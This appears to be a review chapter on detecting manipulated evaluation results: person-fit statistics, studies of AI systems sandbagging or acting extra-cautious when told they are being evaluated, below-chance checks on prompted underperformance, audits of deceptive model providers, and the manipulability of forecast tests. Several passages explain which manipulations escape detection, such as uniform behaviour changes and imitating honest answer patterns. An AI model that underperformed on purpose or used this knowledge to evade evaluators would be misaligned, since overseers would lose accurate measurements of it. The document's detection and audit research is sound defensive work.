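Person-fit statistics come from educational testing, where examiners use them to look for cheating and careless work. Suppose the evaluation model gives the system a success probability Pᵢ on item i, and let Xᵢ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l = Σᵢ [ Xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − Xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ) ].

A low value means an improbable pattern, but the value also depends on how long and how hard the test is. The most popular person-fit statistic, l_z, therefore subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation:

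l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l).

Under the model, Xᵢ has mean Pᵢ, so the numerator simplifies to Σᵢ (Xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ, where wᵢ = ln(Pᵢ/(1 − Pᵢ)). The variance is Σᵢ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). The weight wᵢ is positive for items the system will probably pass and negative for items it will probably fail. Failing an easy item and passing a hard one therefore both lower l_z.

In this example, two systems answer four items with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. One passes the two easiest items and the other passes the two hardest. The last two columns show what each item adds to the numerator.

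| Success probability | Weight | Passes the two easiest | Passes the two hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0.25 | −0.59 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.28 | −1.11 |
| Total | | 1.03 | −4.79 |
| l_z (total divided by 1.10) | | +0.9 | −4.4 |

Both systems have two right answers out of four, so their scores don't reveal the difference.

On a long test, l_z is approximately standard normal if the model is right and the ability is known, so it falls below −1.645 in about 5% of cases. Four items are too few for this approximation. A standard normal variable falls below −4.4 about six times in a million, but the second pattern has a probability of 0.0012 under the model. On a short test, the evaluator should simulate patterns from the evaluation model and count how many have an l_z at least as low as the observed value.

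### When the same answers determine the ability

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the system's ability from the same answers that l_z is used to check. The same double use of data weakens posterior predictive checks. In the Rasch model, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, so the differences Xᵢ − Pᵢ add up to zero. If all items were equally difficult, these differences would all have the same weight, and l_z would be zero for every pattern.

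Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it in a simpler way. The corrected variance is

Σᵢ wᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − (Σᵢ Pᵢ′wᵢ)² / I,

where Pᵢ′ is the rate at which the success probability rises with ability, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers determine the ability. For the four items above, the correction makes almost no difference if they discriminate equally, because they include both easy and hard ones. It matters much more on a test that is easy throughout. If a long test has equal numbers of items with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the correction removes 93% of the variance. The uncorrected l_z then has a standard deviation of about 0.26 instead of 1. A cutoff of −1.645 is more than six of these standard deviations below the mean, so the test would flag almost nobody.

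The choice of statistic matters here too. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* explains why l_z is most sensitive to random answering. Random answering makes every response pattern equally probable, so the ratio between a pattern's likelihood under random answering and its likelihood under the evaluation model depends only on the latter, which l_z measures. It is less sensitive to other habits, such as choosing the same option throughout.

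A low l_z can also occur when nobody has altered the answers. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) computed a similar statistic for AI systems on medical exam questions and found misfits among both strong and weak systems. In one group, the main cause was sensitivity to question format. A flagged system may therefore just have unusual strengths and weaknesses, or the item parameters may be wrong.

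### Person-fit on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit can detect systems that change their behaviour during a safety evaluation. The statistic l_z assumes that one ability explains the answers, but the eight benchmarks they gave to 192 systems measure several. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the systems' estimated abilities and fitted badly (RMSEA 0.32). Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. The three-factor solution is also uncertain, since some criteria favoured two factors and no solution reached a good RMSEA.

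Pooling the benchmarks would make some honest systems look suspicious. Systems that refuse readily do well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on benchmarks of harmful requests have a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. The researchers therefore computed l_z on HarmBench alone, using 196 items.

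Person-fit statistics also treat the item parameters as known, which is a strong assumption with fewer than 200 systems. When the researchers fitted the 2PL to one half of the systems, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding priors to the fit raised this to 76%.

The researchers altered the system's behaviour by using a system prompt to tell it that an evaluation was under way and ask for maximum caution. They gave this instruction plainly, through a persona, or with an incentive. In the *uniform* condition, it applied to every item. In the *targeted* condition, it applied only to the category of harm where the system was weakest, and in the *triggered* condition, only to items that contained a certain phrase. The researchers call all of this sandbagging, but extra caution *raises* the score because a refusal counts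 as a right answer. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the system is safer than it is in ordinary use.

The auditor knew the item parameters but had no honest answers from the suspect system. The test flagged a run if l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of the 171 genuine systems with scores on these items. Under a normal distribution, the cutoff would have been −1.28, so l_z probably varied less than the normal approximation implies, as Sinharay's analysis would suggest. Setting the cutoff from real systems avoids relying on that approximation. The table shows how many altered runs the test flagged.

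| Where the instruction applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category (targeted) | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with a phrase (triggered) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item (uniform) | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

With about 30 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the 90% figure is roughly 75% to 97%, even if the runs were independent. Using 100 items instead of 196 made little difference under the plain instruction.

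A false-positive rate of 10% is high if altered behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 200 systems behave selectively and the test catches nine of them. It will also flag about 19 of the other 190, so about two thirds of the flagged systems will be false positives. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deception. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the rate as a policy choice about how many genuine systems an auditor is willing to re-examine.

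### Why uniform changes escape

Targeted caution makes a system refuse difficult requests in one category while its other answers stay the same. No single ability level fits both sets of answers, so l_z falls. Uniform caution makes the system resemble one that is stricter about everything. The estimated ability rises, and the answers fit the new estimate, so l_z does not fall.

The same applies to a system that hides its abilities. Suppose a test has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, and a strong system normally passes 99% of the easy items and 73% of the hard ones. If it spoils half of its answers at random, it passes about 50% and 37%, or 43 items. Under the Rasch model, a weaker, honest system with that score would typically pass 80% of the easy items and 7% of the hard ones, so the strong system's l_z would be around −10. But if the strong system has the same chance of passing each item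 as the weaker one, it also passes about 43 items, and its l_z averages about zero. If its answers are also independent, the two systems produce the same distribution of marks, so no statistic computed from those marks can tell them apart.

Detecting a uniform change therefore requires information from outside the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each system's ability on a 40-item test with its historical estimate, and flagged differences larger than the smallest that a test of this length can normally detect. Uniform caution raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1. Targeted and triggered caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35. The comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that person-fit had missed. Together, the comparison and person-fit caught 94–97% of runs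 in each condition.

The paper gives no false-positive rate for the combination. The rate must be at least 10%, because a flag from either test is enough. The comparison also requires an honest historical estimate, which doesn't exist for a new system and may not exist for an old one. An ordinary update can cause a large shift too.

Short tests make this comparison easier to repeat. In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator chooses each item based on the answers so far, preferring items the system has about an even chance of passing. On three of the refusal benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

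### Recognising a system by its answers

Two different systems can have the same ability, so an unchanged ability estimate doesn't prove that the provider is still running the same system. A 40-item test could separate 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of systems on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities on every benchmark but typically differed on 1,052 items.

A *response fingerprint* uses these differences. The auditor stores each system's answers to 500 selected items, later collects new answers and finds the stored set that best matches them. In a test with 16 endpoints (addresses through which users reach a system), the method identified 13 of 14 distinct systems. Two catalogue entries agreed with each other more closely than either did with itself on a second run, so they were probably the same system under two names. Unlike the two-sample test of an API described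 earlier, this method needs stored answers but no trusted copy of the weights.

The auditor first has to measure how often an unchanged endpoint's results differ between runs. The median was 2.8% of items on one benchmark but 25% on TruthfulQA, where small changes in wording can move an answer across the scoring threshold. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. The paper concludes that the system's behaviour had changed, because the expected difference from resampling was 2.0%. The evidence looks much weaker when the 33.6% is compared with the median of 25%.

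Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that they tested only systems that were following a prompt. Systems trained to behave differently under evaluation might be harder to detect, and the experiments don't show that any of the three tests would detect a system trained to evade them. The systems were also told about the evaluation in their prompts, whereas a deployed system would have to recognise one from the questions or the setting. The detection rates therefore don't measure how often systems recognise evaluations, or how consistently they would act on that recognition.

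### Information in the wrong answers

Person-fit statistics use only whether each answer is right or wrong. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can also look at *which* wrong answers the system chooses. Clinical psychologists use a related idea to detect patients who feign memory loss. If each question has two options, a patient who remembers nothing should be right about half the time. A patient who is right much less often probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

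Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this on three small language models from 2024. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects after being told to underperform. Accuracy was not significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

The systems failed to trigger the check for different reasons. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B's accuracy in economics did fall, from 49% to 30%, but because it gave E or F for 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. A check on the distribution of letters would easily have detected the change, although it requires an honest run for comparison. When given the more precise instruction to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen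 and Phi were right as little as 2–3% of the time.

*Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends screening for such patterns before interpreting a score, as some personality questionnaires do. An evaluator can also shuffle the options and see whether the system keeps choosing the same letter or the same content. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concedes that a sophisticated system could imitate an honest system's accuracy and spread of letters. Cacioli adds that stronger systems might avoid correct answers rather than favour certain letters, in which case checking for below-chance accuracy could work after all.

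### Comparing a provider's answers with prior knowledge

A provider can change the answers even if the system under test behaves consistently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up. As a result, the service looked cleaner in the regulators' searches than it was.

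Researchers have mostly studied this problem in fairness audits. A common measure is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 10 percentage points. An auditor sends a set of cases to the provider and passes the system if the gap is below some limit. The provider can pass by changing a few of the decisions it reports to the auditor while leaving its customers' decisions unchanged.

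In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) also require the answers to be plausible. The auditor defines a set of systems that an honest provider might reasonably run, and treats answers as manipulated if no system in the set would give them.

This fails if the provider knows which systems the auditor considers plausible. The auditor must believe that at least one of them is fair, since otherwise there would be no need for an audit. The provider can therefore give the answers of a plausible system that is also fair, and pass both tests. This is true however the auditor defines plausibility. The same problem applies to person-fit tests with published item parameters, because anyone who has the parameters can work out which patterns of answers would pass.

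Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore give the auditor a private set of cases with known right answers. An honest system should be reasonably accurate on them, so the auditor rejects answers with too many errors. In an invented example, the set has 500 people from each of two groups, an honest system would have an error rate of 15%, and the auditor accepts up to 18%. Closing a 10-point gap between the groups takes 50 changed answers. If all 50 were right before the change, the error rate rises to 20% and the auditor detects the manipulation. If 30 were right and 20 wrong, it rises only to 16% and the provider passes.

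The auditor's chance of detecting manipulation depends on how the allowed error compares with the distance between the true answers and the nearest fair ones. If the true answers are perfectly fair, that chance is zero in the paper's mathematical model, because a provider that moves its answers towards fairness never leaves the plausible set. If the allowed error is no larger than that distance, detection is certain, but then no plausible system is fair, so the auditor knows the result before asking a question.

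In experiments on photographs and census data, the provider could usually hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 cases to as many as 5,000, the gap that the provider could hide shrank to zero in one experiment, which tested whether a system could recognise that a person in a photograph was smiling. Some of the gap could still be hidden in the other three, one on another feature of the photographs and two on predicting employment with different kinds of system. Honest systems have similar accuracy on an easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors, but on a hard task a dishonest provider's extra errors look like ordinary ones. Even these results assume a very strict limit, the error rate of the best system the researchers trained, and an honest provider with a slightly worse system could fail it.

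### Hiding which answers the auditor will read

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, try to stop the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of excess gap. Their *oblivious audit* conceals which answers count:

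1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set of cases.
2. The provider records its system's answer to every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short cryptographic summary that commits it to these answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks a smaller audit set at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor computes the gap on the audit set and compares it with the limit.

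The third step uses *private information retrieval*. Suppose the recorded answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. Multiplying them by 0, 0, 1 and 0 and adding the results gives 1, the third answer. The auditor encrypts the multipliers before sending them. The provider can do the arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, but only the auditor can decrypt the result. The digest lets the auditor check that the provider hasn't changed its answers since the second step.

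The provider therefore has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. Even then, a random audit set could show a larger gap by chance. According to the paper's theorem, the provider passes with probability at least 1 − δ if it reduces the gap on the candidate set to the auditor's limit minus

√(2 ln(4/δ) / n),

where n is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. The theorem gives a number of changes that is *enough* to pass, but doesn't prove that fewer would fail. The margin is also large. With 200 people per group and δ = 0.05, it is 21 percentage points, so under any limit below that, the theorem can't promise the provider a pass even if it removes the gap completely.

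Changing more answers makes the provider easier to catch if the auditor already knows some of them. The auditor includes *canaries*, cases whose answers it has obtained independently, for instance through the provider's public service. If the provider changes a share s of its answers and can't recognise a given canary with probability q, then k canaries reveal at least one change with probability

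1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ.

Godinot and colleagues calculated this with 50 canaries for a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. Their figures match q = 0.8.

| Data and groups compared | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Detected, ordinary | Detected, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest of defendants, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
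| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider changes four times as many answers in the oblivious audit, but the candidate set is twice as large, so the share of changed answers only doubles. It doubles because the calculation assumes that the provider removes its whole gap instead of half, since the margin exceeds the auditor's limit in all the paper's experiments. If the provider removed only half its gap across the candidate set, it would change the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the larger set alone wouldn't make the canaries more likely to reveal it. But its remaining gap would be right at the limit, and it would fail about half of the time. In the oblivious audit, the provider therefore has to choose between a higher risk of detection and a higher risk of failure.

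### What the protocol costs and whom it requires the auditor to trust

The cryptography takes little time. Retrieving one answer took about 1 millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The smaller database could hold about a million yes-or-no answers. Producing answers that the auditor never reads is a larger burden. If the audit set is 400 cases out of 2,000 candidates, the provider has to run its system on all 2,000, five times as many as the auditor needs. The extra runs are trivial for a credit model but could be expensive for an AI agent that works on each task for hours.

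The auditor doesn't have to trust the provider to treat the audited cases like the others, because the provider can't tell them apart. The provider reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which helps protect its system from copying. But both have to assume that the encryption is secure and that the candidate set represents the cases the system handles in practice. A regulator also needs the power to make the provider take part.

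The digest proves that the recorded answers haven't changed, but not that they came from the system customers use. A provider could answer the whole candidate set with a different system. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't prevent such manipulation, and suggest a stronger alternative in which the provider runs its system on encrypted questions. This would remove the need for a shared candidate set, but would take far more computing and often require changes to the system.

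Canaries from the public service can expose a substitute system, but language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a difference may not mean the system has changed. If an unchanged system differs from its earlier results on 2.8% of items, as on one of the safety benchmarks, at least one of 50 canaries will differ 76% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5%, the auditor has to require at least five differences before raising an alarm. If the provider has changed 5.6% of its answers and can't recognise any canaries, the chance of detecting the changes is then just under 40%, compared with 94% if the system always repeated its answers. More canaries or repeated runs would help, but both add to the cost of the audit.

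### Unpredictable baselines and hidden questions

Statistical tests for altered answers need a baseline that the provider can't imitate. Published item parameters help detect clumsy changes and honest mistakes, but they are a weak baseline against a capable provider. Private reference answers are stronger, as long as the provider doesn't learn which questions they cover. Answers collected from ordinary accounts are stronger still if the provider can't distinguish those accounts from real customers, because it could then reliably match the collected answers only by giving real customers the altered answers too.

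An oblivious audit stops the provider from tailoring its answers to the audit set, and it doesn't require a model of honest behaviour. It still requires canaries to link the answers to the deployed system, so the two approaches work better together. An auditor could also compute l_z on the retrieved answers to test whether the provider or the system selectively changed answers across the candidate set.

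Even if the audit set is hidden from the provider, the system may still recognise that it is being tested, because it has to answer every case in the candidate set. If those cases look like a benchmark, the system can behave differently on all of them, and the auditor will retrieve an accurate record of how it behaves when tested rather than in normal use. Drawing the candidate set from real use, with users' consent and without personal details, would make the test harder to recognise. But the auditor would then have to mark answers to users' questions, many of which may have no agreed right answer.

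## Forecast tests that can be passed without knowledge, and tests that cannot

An evaluator can avoid leaked or disputed answers by asking a system for the probabilities of future events and waiting to see what happens. But a forecaster may pass such a test without knowing anything about the events. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) describes the research on this problem as "strategic hypothesis testing" and contrasts an informed forecaster, who knows the process that generates the data and reports its probabilities, with an ignorant one, who knows only the test and wants to pass it.

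### Passing the calibration test on every sequence

A single outcome can't show whether a stated probability was right. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the general difficulty: the predictions are continuous probabilities, but only discrete outcomes are observable. The calibration test, which the statistician Philip Dawid studied in 1982, therefore groups forecasts. If the task is to forecast rain, the tester collects all the days with the same forecast and compares it with the share of those days on which it rained. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the field, measure the discrepancy after t days by

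C = Σₚ (nₚ/t)(ρₚ − p)²,

where nₚ is the number of days with forecast p and ρₚ is the share of them with rain. A forecaster is well calibrated if C approaches zero as the days accumulate. Dawid proved that an informed forecaster will be.

A calibrated forecast can be nearly useless. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% has a perfect calibration score of zero, and so does one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet one has a worse score, 0.01, although these forecasts are far more informative than a constant 50%.

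The constant forecast passes only because half of the days are wet. But in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated on *every* sequence of wet and dry days, with no knowledge of the weather.

The randomness is essential because an opponent who knows a forecaster's fixed rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or less and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 points, so C is at least 0.25. This strategy no longer works if the forecaster draws each forecast at random, because the opponent can know the odds of each forecast but not which one will be drawn.

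Foster and Vohra's survey proves a slightly weaker version of the result with a game. The forecaster wants C to be low, and an imaginary opponent called Nature wants it to be high. The forecaster may use only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. If Nature has to reveal the odds with which it will choose the weather, the forecaster can work out the true probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. With enough days, the expected value of C is then at most 1/k.

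The forecaster doesn't know Nature's odds, but by the minimax theorem it doesn't need to. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who can secure a result by responding to the opponent's odds can secure the same result by randomising without knowing them. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected value of C at or below 1/k on every sequence.

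The tester can make the test stricter by checking calibration on particular days. If two dry days always alternate with two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it always rains on the day after two dry days, so the forecast fails a check restricted to those days. However, according to Foster and Vohra, a more elaborate random strategy can pass any countable list of such checks at once, including every rule for choosing days that a computer could follow.

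### Why the result applies to almost any test

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem isn't specific to calibration. Suppose that a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes, and that it passes an informed forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true process is. An ignorant forecaster can then also pass with probability at least 1 − ε, on every sequence of outcomes. The argument has four steps:

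1. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes. The forecaster chooses a process, which supplies a forecast for each period given the outcomes so far. The forecaster wins by passing the test.
2. Suppose that Nature has to reveal its strategy. A random strategy is a probability distribution over sequences, so it is itself a process that the forecaster could announce.
3. The forecaster announces it. Since this is now the true process, the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε.
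4. Nature therefore has no strategy that holds the forecaster below 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a random strategy that passes with at least this probability on every sequence.

Step 2 assumes the forecaster may announce any process, including any mixture of other processes. Step 3 uses the guarantee that the test passes the true process, whatever it is, because Nature could have chosen any process. Step 4 needs the fixed deadline, which gives the game the continuity that this version of the minimax theorem requires. The forecaster must also know the test, since the winning strategy depends on it.

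Keeping the choice of test secret doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from a set of known ones. If each test in the set passes the truth with high probability, so does the random draw, and the same argument applies.

The proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but not how to find it. Foster and Vohra describe a test in which the outcomes encode a number followed by its possible factors. The tester can check the factors quickly, but an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible. For other tests, the strategy is easy to find. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) considers a test that passes a forecaster if the observed outcomes were more probable under the forecast than under a fixed benchmark. If the benchmark is ten tosses of a fair coin, each of the 1,024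 possible sequences has probability 1/1,024. The ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. Unless the excluded sequence occurs, the outcomes are slightly more probable under the forecast than under the benchmark, so the forecaster passes with probability 1,023/1,024, however the outcomes are generated. If the coin is fair, an informed forecaster who says so fails, because the outcomes are equally probable under the forecast and the benchmark.

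### Asking about histories that did not occur

*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extends Sandroni's result to tests that let the tester see infinitely many forecasts and outcomes before reaching a verdict. An ignorant forecaster can still pass such a test if it uses only the forecasts actually made and, with high probability, passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The ordinary minimax theorem doesn't cover this case, so the proof has the players move one period at a time and relies on a theorem about infinite games.

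Shmaya's result covers all *Borel* tests, a very broad class that includes the calibration tests. One exception is a non-Borel test, which is of little practical use because its existence depends on the axiom of choice. Another is a test that requires repeated forecasts of an event that no finite number of outcomes can settle, such as whether it will rain on infinitely many days.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, instead require a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history. The tester can then use predictions for histories that never occur. The test works as follows:

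1. The tester lists infinitely many sequences s¹, s² and so on, such that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. All sequences with finitely many wet days would do.
2. For each listed sequence sⁱ, the tester finds a time t late enough that, under the announced theory, the outcomes have a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) of matching sⁱ up to t and departing from it later.
3. All the sequences that match some sⁱ up to its time t, except the listed sequences themselves, form a rejection region. Adding up the probabilities gives at most 1/2^k for the whole region.
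4. The tester does this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and rejects the theory if the actual outcomes lie in every region.

The test rejects a correct theory with probability zero, because the theory's rejection regions become arbitrarily improbable. An ignorant forecaster can choose a theory at random, but the rejection regions for all the theories surround the same listed sequences, so they overlap heavily. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any random strategy, there are sequences on which the forecaster is certain to fail.

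These sequences form a topologically large set, but the set can still have a very low probability. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can still pass with high probability on a set of sequences whose probability is close to one under every process in the list. So Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster.

A variant of the test can reject in finite time, with a small probability of rejecting a correct theory. But Foster and Vohra note that the number of outcomes needed to reject an ignorant forecaster depends on the forecaster and can be extremely large. The forecaster also has to supply far more predictions than usual. Even for 20 yes-or-no events, a complete theory gives probabilities for more than a million possible histories.

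### Limiting the possible processes

A tester who knows something about the data can use a much more practical test. Pomatto considers a tester with a *paradigm*, a set of processes that might have generated the data. The forecaster must announce a process from this set, and the test has to pass the true process only if it is in the set. The test is nonmanipulable if, for every strategy an ignorant forecaster could use, there is a process in the set under which the forecaster fails with high probability.

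Suppose a tester knows that the outcomes are tosses of one of ten coins, whose probabilities of heads are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster names a coin and passes if the share of heads is closer to that coin's probability than to any other's. With 400 tosses, an informed forecaster passes at least about 95% of the time. Any strategy an ignorant forecaster uses will have a 10% chance or less of naming at least one of the coins, and that coin may be the one tossed, so no strategy can guarantee much more than a 10% chance of passing. Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 100 coins, with probabilities one percentage point apart, and 40,000 tosses to distinguish them.

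Sandroni's argument fails for this test at step 2. Nature can draw one of the ten coins at random, but "a coin drawn at random from the ten" isn't in the paradigm, so the forecaster can't announce it. Similarly, under Pomatto's general condition, a paradigm is testable if and only if, for some prior over its processes, the average process is far enough from every process in the paradigm. The tester can then pass forecasters who gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than this average did. For a given sample size and rate of false rejections, some likelihood-ratio test is harder to manipulate than any other kind of test.

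Statistical models of benchmarks often assume that the items are exchangeable. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) examines whether this assumption gives the tester enough knowledge to design a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass. The table shows which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass, among those that use only the forecasts actually made and accept correct forecasts with high probability.

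| Processes the tester allows | Fixed number of outcomes | Infinitely many outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Any process | All tests manipulable | All Borel tests manipulable |
| Exchangeable processes | All tests manipulable | A nonmanipulable test exists |

Assuming exchangeability doesn't help when the number of outcomes is fixed. A mixture of exchangeable processes is also exchangeable, so the forecaster can still announce Nature's strategy in step 2.

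With infinitely many outcomes, de Finetti's theorem lets the tester treat the sequence as repeated tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, q, is drawn from a prior. The long-run share of heads equals q, and the tester can work out the forecaster's prior from the forecasts. The first forecast is the prior mean of q. If the first toss is heads, the next forecast is the mean of q² divided by the mean of q. Together with the later forecasts, these determine the whole prior. The tester can then apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test to the prior and the value of q. No finite number of tosses is enough for this test, although a finite number may give a very accurate estimate of q.

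### Comparing several forecasters

A tester may only need to know which of several forecasters is better. According to Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a test that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed in 2008 compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the observed outcomes. If one forecaster is informed, either the test identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were close to the informed ones. The tester can reach any desired precision in a fixed, finite time.

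In the *cross-calibration* test, the tester groups the days by both forecasters' forecasts. If one forecaster says 30% and the other says 70% on the same days, the share of wet days can't match both. An informed forecaster passes whatever the other forecaster does, and an ignorant one fails under most possible processes, with "most" again meant in the topological sense.

Olszewski and Sandroni objected in 2009 that a comparison may not include an informed forecaster. According to Foster and Vohra's summary of their result, if a comparative test selects any forecaster who knows the truth, forecasters who all lack this knowledge can independently produce forecasts that pass, whatever the outcomes. A stricter version of cross-calibration prevents several ignorant forecasters from passing together, but it fails some informed ones. The two sides make different assumptions, so their results don't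 conflict. A comparison can identify an informed forecaster among ignorant ones, but a tester who doesn't know whether any of them is informed can't treat the winner as an expert.

Comparison also offers less protection if the forecaster can predict the rival's forecasts. Foster and Vohra observe that if the rival's method and the comparison rule are both known, together they amount to a known test, so the earlier results apply.

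Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, argue that a tester who rejects the only available forecaster has to rely on some other forecast anyway, perhaps an untested one. They therefore rank forecasters without certifying either. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, the rank of the first forecaster is

f / (f + g),

where f and g are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the observed outcomes. Suppose that a fair coin lands heads ten times in 20 tosses. A forecaster who said 60% before every toss gave this sequence about 18,000 times the probability that a forecaster who said 10% did, and gets a rank above 0.9999, although both were wrong about the coin. If two forecasters differ enough, the ranking becomes reliable within a finite time that doesn't depend on the true process. But no comparison can always rank the informed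 forecaster higher, because some rival theories are too similar to the truth for even infinite data to separate them with certainty.

### Contracts that only the informed would accept

The tester can also screen forecasters by offering a contract. Olszewski and Sandroni describe one that pays the forecaster for a theory but imposes a larger penalty if a test rejects it. Suppose the payment is 10, the penalty is 100, and the test rejects a correct theory 5% of the time. An informed forecaster expects to gain 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, and so accepts. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can secure the same expected gain on every sequence of outcomes and will also accept. If the test is nonmanipulable, the ignorant forecaster would lose about 90 on some sequence. An ignorant forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case will refuse it, but one who considers that sequence unlikely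 may accept.

Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, need only one event and two forecasters. Each forecaster receives the rival's squared error minus their own, summed over the possible outcomes, plus a small bonus ε. An informed forecaster expects at least ε, because no rival can have a lower expected error. An ignorant forecaster has to consider that the rival may know the truth. Suppose that the probability of rain could be either 20% or 80%. The safest forecast is 50%, whose expected error exceeds that of the true probability by 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. If ε is below 0.18, an ignorant forecaster who judges by the worst case will refuse. (The paper sets ε at half the squared distance between two plausible forecasts, which would be 0.36 here and make the 50% forecast profitable. To deter this forecast, ε has to be below a quarter of that distance.)

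One event is enough because the contract relies on the forecaster's caution, not on statistical evidence. But to set ε, the tester has to know which forecasts an ignorant forecaster considers plausible. The contract also fails if ignorant forecasters coordinate, since two identical forecasts each earn ε.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines an expert as someone who can acquire information, not someone who already knows the probabilities. The contract pays the forecaster a fixed amount. The forecaster names one outcome as the least likely and pays a penalty if it occurs. In the paper's example, there are two possible outcomes, and each of two theories gives a different outcome a 75% probability. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time. A forecaster who considers both theories equally likely pays the penalty with probability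 1/2 without the study and 3/8 with it.

Suppose the payment is 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5. An expert with these beliefs expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts. A non-expert with the same beliefs expects 45 − 50 = −5 and refuses. Experts accept these terms regardless of what they believe about the two theories, but so do overconfident non-experts, because a non-expert who is sure of either theory expects to gain 20.

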